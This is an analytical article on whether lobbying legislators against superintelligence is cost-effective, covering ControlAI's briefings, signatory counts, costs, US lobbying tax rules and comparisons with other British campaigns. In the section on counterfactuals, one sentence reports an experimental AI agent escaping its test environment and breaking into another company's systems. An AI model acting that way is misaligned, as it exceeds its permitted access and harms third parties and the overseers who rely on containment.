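# The cost-effectiveness of lobbying legislators to reduce catastrophic AI risk

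## What is being estimated, and who estimates it

Lobbying on catastrophic AI risk means trying to persuade legislators to pass laws that would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. Much of the lobbying concerns superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all tasks. A few small non-profits have done this work since about 2023, mainly in Britain and the United States and more recently in Canada and Germany. They, their donors and their critics disagree about how much a given sum spent on lobbying reduces the risk, and whether it would reduce the risk more if spent on technical safety research, policy research or elections.

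### What the campaigns do and ask for

The core activity is parliamentary outreach, which is direct contact with legislators and their staff, mostly through briefings, to change what they say and do. It is one form of advocacy, which is any work to change policy by persuading the public or decision-makers. The best-documented case is ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its staff write to legislators they have never met to ask for a meeting, where they explain the extinction risk and then ask the legislator to sign a short public statement. Legislators who sign are called signatories, and some go on to speak in debates or to table amendments and bills. This sequence, with a count at each step, is called a funnel, and the share of people at one step who reach the next is the conversion rate. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary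 outreach* divides the funnel into outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. ControlAI also gives members of the public tools for writing to their own representatives.

What legislators agree to varies by country, and this matters for any estimate. British signatories call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which could mean anything from a reporting duty to a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has stronger wording for legislators outside Britain, calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. In the United States, ControlAI advocates a global prohibition and declines to support moratoriums on data centres because it says they do not deal with the extinction risk. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* gives a fuller list of policies: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence,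 a prohibition on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement that companies show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and a licensing system for advanced development.

Two bills from September 2026 illustrate what a ban could contain. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, curb the precursors of superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports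 that their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The summary from Sanders's office lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people who try to evade the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Not all advocates who worry about the same risk want this. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two American sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". A disclosure rule is easier to pass than a ban but, on most accounts of the danger, would reduce it less. So an estimate of what lobbying achieves has to specify which law the lobbying is for.

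### The organisations and their funders

Besides ControlAI, four American organisations come up repeatedly in the debate. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which closed in 2025 for lack of money, aimed to "directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation", in the words of its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. PauseAI US, the American branch of a grassroots movement to halt the development of the most advanced AI, trains volunteers to lobby their own representatives. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, presents its work in terms of national security and American leadership in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a bipartisan group in Washington that works on present harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones.

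Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest institutional funder of AI safety work. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, describes it as having close ties to many top AI executives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grantmaker, has backed several lobbying groups, including CAIP. Individual donors matter more here than in most of philanthropy, for legal reasons explained below. Some donors now prefer funding elections to funding lobbying. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 cycle.

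Most published estimates of what AI lobbying achieves come from people with ties to the groups that do it. Green-Lowe's account of CAIP's value was also an appeal for money to keep it open. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this as a potential conflict of interest. Political scientists and economists who study lobbying have no such stake, but they have mostly studied other causes and lobbyists.

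### From money to lower risk

Every estimate, whoever makes it, rests on the same chain of causes. Money pays for staff time, and staff use the time to get meetings. Some meetings lead to commitments. Some commitments lead to bills, and a few bills become law. AI companies then comply with the law or evade it, and if enough of them comply, the chance of a catastrophe falls. A short formula covers the whole chain:

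```
risk reduction per dollar = (ΔP × R − H) ÷ C
```

ΔP is the probability that the legislature adopts the policy in time if the campaign runs, minus the probability if it doesn't. Timing matters because a ban passed after someone has built superintelligence may be worth nothing. ΔP covers every step from staff time to enacted law.

R is the fall in the probability of catastrophe if the legislature adopts the policy. It depends on compliance, enforcement and what other countries do. For a British law, what other countries do matters most. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's British campaign, as saying that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". A ban that binds only developers in Britain would leave most of the danger in place. ControlAI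 accepts this, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement. R for Britain therefore depends mostly on whether one country's law would lead to a treaty. ControlAI (2026) thinks a "critical mass" of countries could make that happen, once they take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war.

H is the expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each way the campaign could raise the risk by the size of the increase, then adding the results. A campaign might turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or help to pass a weak law that legislators then treat as sufficient. A ban in one country might also move development to a less careful one. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Ending a campaign can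 also do harm. Green-Lowe warned that CAIP's closure would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to make progress.

C is the cost, which depends on whose work is counted. lgonza attributes ControlAI's British recruitment to the work of about three full-time employees, or three full-time equivalents (FTEs). The whole organisation had between nine and fifteen employees in the same period. If the colleagues who made videos or ran the email campaigns also helped to win signatures, the true cost could be several times that of the three advisers.

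The result is sensitive to the analyst's guesses. Suppose, for example, that a campaign costs $1 million and the analyst has to guess four numbers. The first two make up ΔP, and the last two make up R.

| | Analyst's guess | Truth is half the guess at every link | Truth is double at every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the campaign produces a bill nobody would otherwise have introduced | 20% | 10% | 40% |
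| Chance that the legislature passes it | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Chance that AI companies comply | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Fall in the risk of catastrophe if they comply | 2.5 points | 1.25 points | 5 points |
| Risk reduction for $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 625 |

A twofold error is small for guesses of this kind. Four such errors in the same direction change the answer sixteenfold, and the two outer columns differ by a factor of 256. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the typical combined error would be closer to fourfold. But one person usually supplies all four numbers, and someone who is hopeful about the bill is likely to be hopeful about compliance too.

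The table leaves out H. If the campaign has a 1 percent chance of backfiring and raising the risk by half a percentage point, the expected harm is 1 in 20,000, which halves the analyst's central estimate. In the pessimistic column, that harm is eight times the benefit, so the campaign slightly increases the net expected risk. An estimate made this way can therefore be wrong about whether the campaign raises or lowers the risk, as well as by how much.

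### The counterfactual, attribution and the next dollar

ΔP depends heavily on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the activity being evaluated. Nobody observes this. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had got out of its test area and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ahmed reported the incident in the same article as ControlAI's campaign. A legislator who began to speak about superintelligence that summer may have done so because of a briefing, because of the news, or because the briefing helped them understand the news. If the news alone was the reason, the campaign had no counterfactual effect on that legislator, even if it counts their signature.

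Attribution is the related problem of deciding how much of an outcome is due to one organisation when it has several causes. Counterfactual reasoning can give organisations too much credit in total, or too little. Suppose a bill passes with no votes to spare, and two organisations each won over one of its supporters. The bill would have failed if either organisation had been absent, so each can truthfully claim the whole law, and a donor who adds up their claims counts it twice. If the bill passes with one vote to spare, removing just one of the organisations changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, even though the bill would have failed if both had been absent. Organisations that lobby the same legislators will often be in one of these positions.

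A donor also needs to know what the next dollar will do, and past results are only indirect evidence of that. Average cost-effectiveness is the total good done divided by all the money spent, while marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next unit of money. If a campaign's first $2 million raised the chance of a law by one percentage point, the average is half a point per million, but the third million might add a tenth of a point or two whole points. Returns fall if the staff met the most receptive legislators first. They rise if experience and a list of existing signatories make later meetings easier, or if the campaign is close to the number of votes it needs. ControlAI is making a claim about marginal returns when it says its methods have "significant room to scale with more resources". lgonza concludes from sixteen months of fast recruitment that further funding would be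 among the most cost-effective options available. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument because it draws a conclusion about marginal returns from average results.

### Who may pay for lobbying

US tax law makes some money much easier to spend on lobbying than other money. Most US charities are 501(c)(3) organisations. Gifts to them are tax-deductible, but the law limits their lobbying. *Measuring lobbying activity*, from the US Internal Revenue Service, sets out a test that many of them can elect to use. The allowance starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes, then rises more slowly and stops at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $1.5 million can therefore put $225,000 (15 percent) into lobbying, while one that spends $50 million can put in only $1 million (2 percent). A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the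 excess, and it can lose its exempt status if it lobbies excessively over four years.

The IRS allows a 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare organisation, to lobby as its "sole or primary activity". The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* confirms that there is no limit on the amount. The IRS also allows some election work, provided it is not the organisation's primary activity. But donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. A donor who could deduct a gift at 35 percent would therefore pay $65 after tax to give $100 to a research charity, but the full $100 to give the same amount to a lobbying group.

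Private foundations face a stricter rule. They owe tax on money they spend trying to influence legislation (IRS, *Private foundation taxable expenditures*). A foundation may still give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying (IRS, *General support grants to public charities*). The charity's own limit on lobbying still applies.

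ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a non-profit company in Britain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is also a 501(c)(4). Such groups depend largely on companies and on individuals willing to forgo a tax deduction. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. The source of funding affects C in the formula, because a dollar that a foundation can spend only on research takes no money from lobbying, whereas an individual's dollar could have gone to either.

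### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Campaigns' own counts cover the links from money to meetings and signatures, but don't show what would have happened without the campaign. Comparisons with other campaigns, or comparators, cover the same early links and can indicate whether a count is high for its cost. Histories of particular debates and bills cover the links from commitments toward enacted law, but it is hard to attribute the results to a campaign. Field experiments randomly assign real legislators, in their normal setting, to receive or not receive a treatment such as a briefing. They give the best estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but usually only for the link between contact and what a legislator says or does. Statistical studies of lobbying relate spending to policy outcomes without measuring the steps between,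 mostly for companies that want something narrower than a ban on a technology. No country has had a ban on superintelligence in force, so there is nothing yet to count for the last two links, compliance and the fall in risk. Estimates of those links rest on judgement, sometimes helped by analogies such as nuclear non-proliferation.

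## What campaigns count: meetings, signatures and statements

ControlAI's British campaign has the longest run of published figures, starting in autumn 2024, when the organisation had no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, first looked for those with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so the campaign began sending cold emails to everyone else. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that more people accepted than expected, and that repeated follow-up mattered because a reply often depends on whose email is at the top of the inbox.

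### From cold email to signature

The campaign had held 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians attended 126 and sent only staff to the other 14. MPs accounted for 42 percent of the briefings, the House of Lords for 35 percent, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 percent. That is about 59 briefings with MPs or their staff, in a House of Commons with 650 members. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea (2026), says the cold outreach went to all lawmakers. If so, about one in eleven of the MPs contacted had accepted a briefing after a year and a half.

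A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They first show the legislator a 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. García Martínez starts with the statement because a campaigner who just asserts that AI could cause extinction has to prove it without the experts' backing. The staff then explain that engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and so don't fully understand how they work. Finally, they ask for a signature and the name of a colleague who might be interested. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots.

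Including follow-ups, lgonza counts more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, one of them with the Prime Minister's office. García Martínez had personally delivered over 150 by February. So although about three advisers worked on the campaign, one person, usually with a colleague, held most of its meetings. New funding would pay for other people, who might be better or worse at meeting legislators.

Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that the list of signatories passed 100 in December 2025. The list has grown more slowly since.

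| Date | Signatories in Britain | Share of briefed legislators who signed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
| December 2025 | more than 100 | | Digital Watch |
| January 2026 | more than 110 | about 1 in 2 | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 48.5% | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | more than 125 | | Ahmed |

According to García Martínez, the first supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then rose steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50, and after that each new name took less effort, because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs could see people they trusted on the list. The figures for 2025 fit this account. If nearly all the early signatures came from briefings, one in three of 70 legislators gives about 23 names in mid-May, and the list then grew by about 11 names a month until early December. But from December to May the pace fell to about 5 a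 month, even as García Martínez was writing that the message was spreading "faster and faster". By late July the published total had hardly changed.

The slowdown has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for a donor. The campaign may have already signed up the legislators who were easiest to persuade, in which case the next signature will cost more than the last. Or the staff may have turned to other work. Andrea wrote in March that 2026 would be the year to turn momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change", and advisers helping with amendments and bills have less time to collect signatures. There could also be some new signatures that don't show up in a total given as "more than 125".

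### Whom the conversion rate leaves out

The 48.5 percent conversion rate covers only legislators who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign. lgonza explains that it excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting started. This is sensible because it stops the campaign from claiming that its briefings persuaded people who had already made up their minds.

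It also means that briefings can't account for the whole list. ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 British parliamentarians. If 48.5 percent of 150 signed, that is about 73 people, which leaves around 50 of the 125 who signed by some other route. lgonza's remark that the signatories "came from 160+ meetings" is therefore too simple. A few of the others signed because of emails from the public. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The remaining 40 or so may have heard about the campaign from colleagues or the press. Whether their signatures resulted from the briefings depends on how much of that word of mouth the briefings started.

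The rate also comes only from people who gave 45 minutes to an organisation they had never heard of. The ten in eleven MPs who had not done so by February are probably less curious about AI, or busier. Applying the 48.5 percent rate to them would predict more than 280 further signatures from the Commons, which nothing in the record supports.

But the signing rate rose as the campaign moved past its first contacts. If 23 of the first 70 legislators signed and 73 of the first 150 did, then about 50 of the next 80 did, or over 60 percent. Some of this rise could reflect delayed signatures, since a legislator briefed in the spring of 2025 may have signed in the autumn. Even so, there is no sign up to early 2026 that legislators who accepted later briefings were harder to persuade, so any shortage would be of legislators willing to meet.

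### The cost of a meeting and of a signature

Andrea calls ControlAI's budget small without giving a figure, and lgonza measures resources in staff, so any cost estimate has to start from staff time. Three advisers working for sixteen months make four staff-years. The whole organisation, with nine to fifteen employees, used between twelve and twenty staff-years in the same period. The last two rows of the table assume, for illustration, that a staff-year costs £100,000, including salary, taxes and office costs.

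| | Three parliamentary advisers | Whole organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories per staff-year | 31 | 6 to 10 |
| Staff time per meeting | 1.3 weeks | 4 to 6.5 weeks |
| Staff time per signatory | 1.7 weeks | 5 to 8 weeks |
| Cost per meeting | £2,500 | £7,500 to £12,500 |
| Cost per signatory | £3,200 | £9,600 to £16,000 |

The left column understates the cost because it counts only the advisers, who relied on other people's work. García Martínez shows legislators the results of polls that ControlAI carried out with YouGov, and ControlAI hired parliamentary lawyers to help write a draft bill. Constituents contacted their MPs through a tool that other staff had built. The right column overstates Britain's staff costs because it includes employees who were lobbying in Ottawa, Washington and Berlin or making videos for an international audience. It also leaves out whatever ControlAI paid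 to pollsters, lawyers and other outsiders. A fair figure for staff costs probably lies between the two columns, which differ by a factor of three to five.

The estimate also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says staff began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support that September. If three advisers were working from then on, the estimate falls from 31 signatories per adviser per year to 25.

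Very little of the advisers' time went on the meetings themselves. Two people spending 45 minutes in each of 160 meetings comes to 240 hours, or six of the advisers' 208 working weeks. They spent the rest arranging meetings, preparing for them, following up, and helping signatories with debates and amendments. That help is the purpose of the campaign, so dividing all the advisers' time by the number of signatures overstates the time each signature took. It also makes the campaign look less efficient in the months when the advisers move on from collecting signatures.

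### The same method in other countries

Canada is the best available test of whether the method works without García Martínez. One employee, Samuel Buteau, has run ControlAI's work there since July 2025. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Buteau, writing as Ishual (2026), reports briefing more than 135 Canadian legislators for at least half an hour each by late November 2026, in more than 200 briefings altogether. Over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the Canadian statement, or about 30 per staff-year, which is almost the same as the British figure for the three advisers.

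Buteau briefed nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, a far larger share than the British team reached in the Commons, but at most about 30 percent of the people he briefed are supporters. Perhaps briefing more of a legislature means meeting members who are harder to convince. But the Canadian statement also asks for more, an international prohibition, and legislators have had less time to sign it because it only became public in June 2026.

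Two details make the Canadian numbers harder to interpret. ControlAI's published list of supporters includes Martin Champoux, who signs "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". If the total of 40 includes each of that party's MPs, a single decision by its leadership could account for a large part of it. If not, the total understates the support. ControlAI also says it briefed more than 120 Canadian legislators in just over nine months, including 34 whom Buteau saw in February 2026, yet Ishual's total seven months later is only slightly higher. The two counts may not match, since Ishual includes only briefings that Buteau gave in person and that lasted at least 30 minutes. Still, after spring 2026 Buteau seems to have mostly gone back to people he had already met. A count of legislators briefed would show that as a slump, even if the repeat meetings were what won signatures.

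In the United States, ControlAI counts only meetings. lgonza reports that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. ControlAI combines the two groups in its claim to have briefed "over 100 US members of Congress and staff". The combined figure obscures a large difference from Britain, where nine in ten introductory briefings were with the legislator in person. In Germany, where ControlAI also has one employee, it names one supporter. The page naming that supporter looks unfinished, because it says that "Canada should negotiate" the treaty that would protect Germans.

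ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives a newer total of more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the four countries, up from the 279 that Andrea reported in March 2026. This total counts a British peer, a Canadian backbencher and a US senator equally, though they have very unequal power over what AI companies do. It also leaves out access to governments. For the fifteen months from October 2024, lgonza found records of 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one for ControlAI. lgonza warns that the comparison is not like-for-like, because ControlAI targets Parliament and the companies target ministers. But ministers decide which bills the government introduces, so an estimate of cost-effectiveness shouldn't give meetings with ministers the same value as meetings with other lawmakers.

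### The Center for AI Policy's record in Congress

Before it closed, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, or about 17 a month, compared with about 10 a month for ControlAI in Britain. CAIP tried to return to important offices about once a quarter, so many of the 406 will have been repeat visits. It also ran eight briefings on Capitol Hill for more than 150 staffers in total.

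CAIP judged itself partly by its effect on legislation, and did not ask members of Congress to sign a statement. Three times, a congressional office accepted its edits to a draft bill. The changes gave a safety office wider powers, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and gave new authority to agencies able to use it. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases.

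Of these outputs, the edits are the best evidence of influence, because a congressional office had to accept them and comparing the drafts shows what changed. CAIP could have held any number of meetings or made any number of endorsements without changing anything. An accepted edit is also harder to dismiss than a signature, because an office that changes its own bill has to defend the new wording. However, an edit to a bill that never passes has no legal effect.

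Three edits is a small number for two years of work. For every $1 million that CAIP spent in that time, the cost was about $2,500 per meeting or $333,000 per edit. Each figure divides all the spending by a single output, and most of what CAIP was trying to build can't be counted this way. It wanted congressional staff to know and trust it by the time Congress was ready to act on AI, but it ran out of money first. A former staff member who asked whether the work had made a difference concluded that "we don't really know".

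That answer would also fit ControlAI's record. Unlike the other group, ControlAI asks every legislator for the same visible act, so it always has a number to report. How useful that number is depends on what legislators mean by signing.

### What a signature shows

The British statement is milder than descriptions of it suggest. It opens by reporting that prominent people have called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services. Signatories themselves claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and their only request is that the UK keep "its promise" of binding regulation. The statement doesn't mention a ban. lgonza describes it as recognising the extinction risk, but a legislator who thinks that risk is negligible could honestly sign it, because it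 only reports what others have said about extinction.

ControlAI has a reasonable case for counting signatures. Parliamentarians are polite, and García Martínez points out that they won't tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. Friendly words at the end of a briefing are therefore weak evidence. García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that the legislator understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. It is verifiable because anyone can look up the names, whereas a count of private meetings has to be taken on trust. But a signature proves only the last of those three things. Someone who had barely thought about AI before a 45-minute meeting may still have a fairly shallow understanding afterwards, and may sign out of politeness.

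The main objection is that signing takes a backbencher little effort and carries little political risk. ControlAI asks legislators who want to join to send "a quick email". They don't have to vote for anything or back a particular bill, and a government backbencher who signs is only asking ministers to do what they had already promised. Many signatories also have little to lose. Of the 125, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and have no vote on laws made at Westminster. The other 93 divide almost equally between the two Houses, so nearly half are peers, who never face an election, and about 46 are MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons.

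However, when ControlAI first showed the text to several MPs and staffers, they told García Martínez that nobody would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction". The first signatories took a much greater risk of looking foolish than a legislator who joined a list of more than 100 that included a former AI minister and a former defence secretary. So the later signatures, which were the cheapest for ControlAI to obtain, are also the weakest evidence of conviction, and a chart that counts all signatures equally will exaggerate how much commitment the later growth represents. Late signatures are more a tool of the campaign than a measure of its success, since a long list helps to win meetings and reassures the next person asked to sign.

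It is also unclear how many signatories would have reached the same view without ControlAI. Few parliamentarians knew much about AI beforehand, so probably not many would have signed such a statement unprompted in early 2025. That is less certain by 2026. García Martínez says the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress were outside influences that made legislators more receptive, and expects both to grow.

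Signatories' later actions are a better test of a signature's value, and some have gone well beyond the statement they signed. Browne, the former defence secretary, published a commentary with RUSI, a British defence think tank, arguing that all governments could in principle agree on a prohibition (Browne 2026). Writing it took time, and he used his reputation on security to support a much stronger demand than the one he had signed. García Martínez also mentions MPs who called for a ban in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025, but gives only examples, not a total.

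The closest thing to a count of how many signatories would support a ban is a letter from September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. If all of them had already signed ControlAI's statement, about three-quarters of its Westminster signatories were willing to move from regulation to a ban. More would probably have dropped out if the original signatures had meant nothing. The share is lower if the letter attracted new people. Signing a letter also takes little effort, though this one named a specific bill and put signatories from the governing party at odds with their own government.

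## Comparing one campaign with others

It is hard to tell whether 125 signatories is a lot without knowing what other campaigns have achieved. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI's was among the fastest and most staff-efficient campaigns in recent British political history. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which says its co-founder Gabriel Alfour also helped found ControlAI.

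### The eight campaigns

lgonza chose the eight for variety in method, size, political setting and what they asked of legislators. All of them, lgonza writes, are "well known and relatively successful".

Two campaigns used pressure from constituents to win support for climate laws. Friends of the Earth, a large environmental group, ran the Big Ask from 2005 to get binding cuts in carbon emissions. Zero Hour, a much smaller organisation, has campaigned since 2020 for what is now the Climate and Nature Bill. The People's Pledge, launched in 2011, called for a referendum on leaving the European Union. The Conservative Environment Network asks Conservative MPs to affiliate with a set of broad environmental principles. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consists of Conservative MPs who organised open letters against net zero policies. Results UK, an international development charity, runs all-party parliamentary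 groups, informal clubs of MPs and peers interested in a subject.

The last two didn't recruit parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign (PSC) collected pledges from local councillors in 2025, and Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected them from voters before the 2024 election.

For each campaign, lgonza recorded the number of supporters, the time it took to win them, and the number of staff who worked on Parliament. lgonza also rated how much each campaign asked of its supporters. Most staffing figures are ranges, so the last column below gives results for both the low and high ends.

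| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Parliamentary staff (FTE) | Size of the ask (lgonza's rating) | Supporters per FTE per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | High | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | High | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3 to 5 | Moderate | 17 to 29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5 to 2, informal | Medium | 8 to 33 |
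| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | Moderate to high | 6 to 12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3 to 5 | Low | 2 to 3 |
| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 6 to 8 | Low | 1 to 2 |
| PSC pledge | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1 to 3 | High | not comparable |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | unknown | Very low | not comparable |

### Which rankings survive

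lgonza ranks ControlAI's briefings above Zero Hour's constituent pressure on endorsements per FTE. But Zero Hour's range contains ControlAI's 31, and the ranking holds only if Zero Hour had more than about 1.4 parliamentary staff. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group's range also reaches past 31, though its staffing figure is a guess at how much time some sitting MPs spent on it, so it says little either way.

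ControlAI's lead over the People's Pledge is very small. If "about 3" advisers means 3.3, ControlAI's figure drops to 28, which is within the People's Pledge range. The People's Pledge also counted only MPs, whereas 32 of ControlAI's signatories sit in the devolved legislatures. Leaving out those 32 cuts ControlAI's figure to 23, but this is too low because it still counts the staff time spent on devolved legislators. They received 22 percent of ControlAI's introductory briefings, and leaving out the same share of staff time brings the figure back up to 30.

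lgonza also says that the People's Pledge had far more resources than ControlAI. On staff numbers the opposite is true. The People's Pledge had 4 to 6 employees in total, so it recruited 15 to 22 MPs per employee per year. ControlAI had 9 to 15 and recruited 6 to 10 legislators per employee, though some of those employees worked on other countries. The People's Pledge may have had more money, as its chairman was a wealthy Labour donor, but lgonza gives no budget for either campaign.

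The Big Ask's figure is low partly because lgonza divides its 412 signatures by the three and a half years it took to pass the Climate Change Act. Carter and Childs, a political scientist and one of the campaign's organisers, show in their history of the campaign, *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, that all 412 MPs had signed by November 2006, only 18 months after the launch. That makes 275 signatures a year, or 14 to 27 per FTE. They name a core team of only six, which would put the figure at 46 per FTE, but many other people at Friends of the Earth worked on the campaign too.

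Counting only paid staff makes campaigns that relied on volunteers look more cost-effective than they were. Zero Hour has more than 75,000 registered supporters, and its MPs signed largely because of them. Including the value of volunteers' time would rank ControlAI higher.

Only the Conservative Environment Network and Results UK fall far enough below ControlAI that errors of this size don't matter. Their periods are also the longest, which accounts for much of the gap.

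### Campaigns at the same age

Recruitment tends to slow over time, as ControlAI's already has, so a campaign's average rate over 15 or 40 years will nearly always be lower than its rate in the first year and a half. Comparing campaigns at the same age is fairer, and four of them have enough dated counts to do this.

Zero Hour's campaign began on 12 August 2020, according to East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Background to the CEE Bill and the Nature and Climate Declaration*. By March 2021 it had the support of 100 MPs, as reported in LabourList's *100 MPs have backed the climate and ecological emergency bill. Here’s why* (2021). About a year after the campaign began, Sustainable Wales reported that more than 140 MPs and peers supported it.

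| Campaign | Time since launch | Supporters at Westminster |
|---|---|---|
| Big Ask | 7 weeks | more than 200 MPs |
| Big Ask | 15 months | 380 MPs |
| Zero Hour | 7 months | 100 MPs |
| Zero Hour | about 1 year | more than 140 MPs and peers |
| People's Pledge | 1 year | 87 MPs |
| ControlAI | 16 months | 93 MPs and peers, about 46 of them MPs |

On this comparison, ControlAI is the slowest of the four. lgonza is right that Zero Hour recruited at roughly half ControlAI's rate on average over five and a half years, but Zero Hour started much faster and then stopped growing. It had more than 190 MPs in January 2025, according to press coverage that Zero Hour republished, and it still reported 192 in August 2026. Every month without new names lowers its average. If ControlAI's list stayed at 125 until its campaign was as old as Zero Hour's, its average would be 23 a year, about half of Zero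 Hour's 45.

Elections also shrink these lists. Zero Hour's *Our Supporters* page seems to list only sitting members, including several MPs first elected in 2024. If so, the 246 leaves out everyone who signed and then lost their seat, and Zero Hour has recruited more people than lgonza credits it with. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's list has not yet been through a general election.

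lgonza makes one comparison of shares. ControlAI signed up about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians and the PSC about 6.8 percent of all councillors, which lgonza calls surprisingly close. But the PSC took two months and ControlAI sixteen. The 8.9 percent also implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the size of the Commons and the Lords without the devolved legislatures. If that is how lgonza calculated it, the 32 devolved signatories don't belong in the sum, and the share is 6.6 percent.

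### What the supporters agreed to

The Big Ask's 412 supporters had signed an early day motion, a short text that MPs sign to draw attention to an issue and that the Commons hardly ever debates. MPs sign these readily. In November 2006, 213 MPs signed a motion celebrating canals and rivers (UK Parliament's *Inland Waterways (No. 2)* (2006)). *Climate Change And Sustainable Energy Bills* (2005), a motion from the Labour MP Mark Lazarowicz supporting two other climate bills, got 336 signatures in the same session as the Big Ask's.

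Many of the 412 would therefore probably have signed some climate motion without any campaign. If 336 was the normal level of support, the Big Ask added only 76 signatories. It could have added more, because the many constituents it sent to their MPs may well have helped Lazarowicz's motion too. Either way, the Big Ask's speed is a poor guide to the speed of a campaign that asks for something harder.

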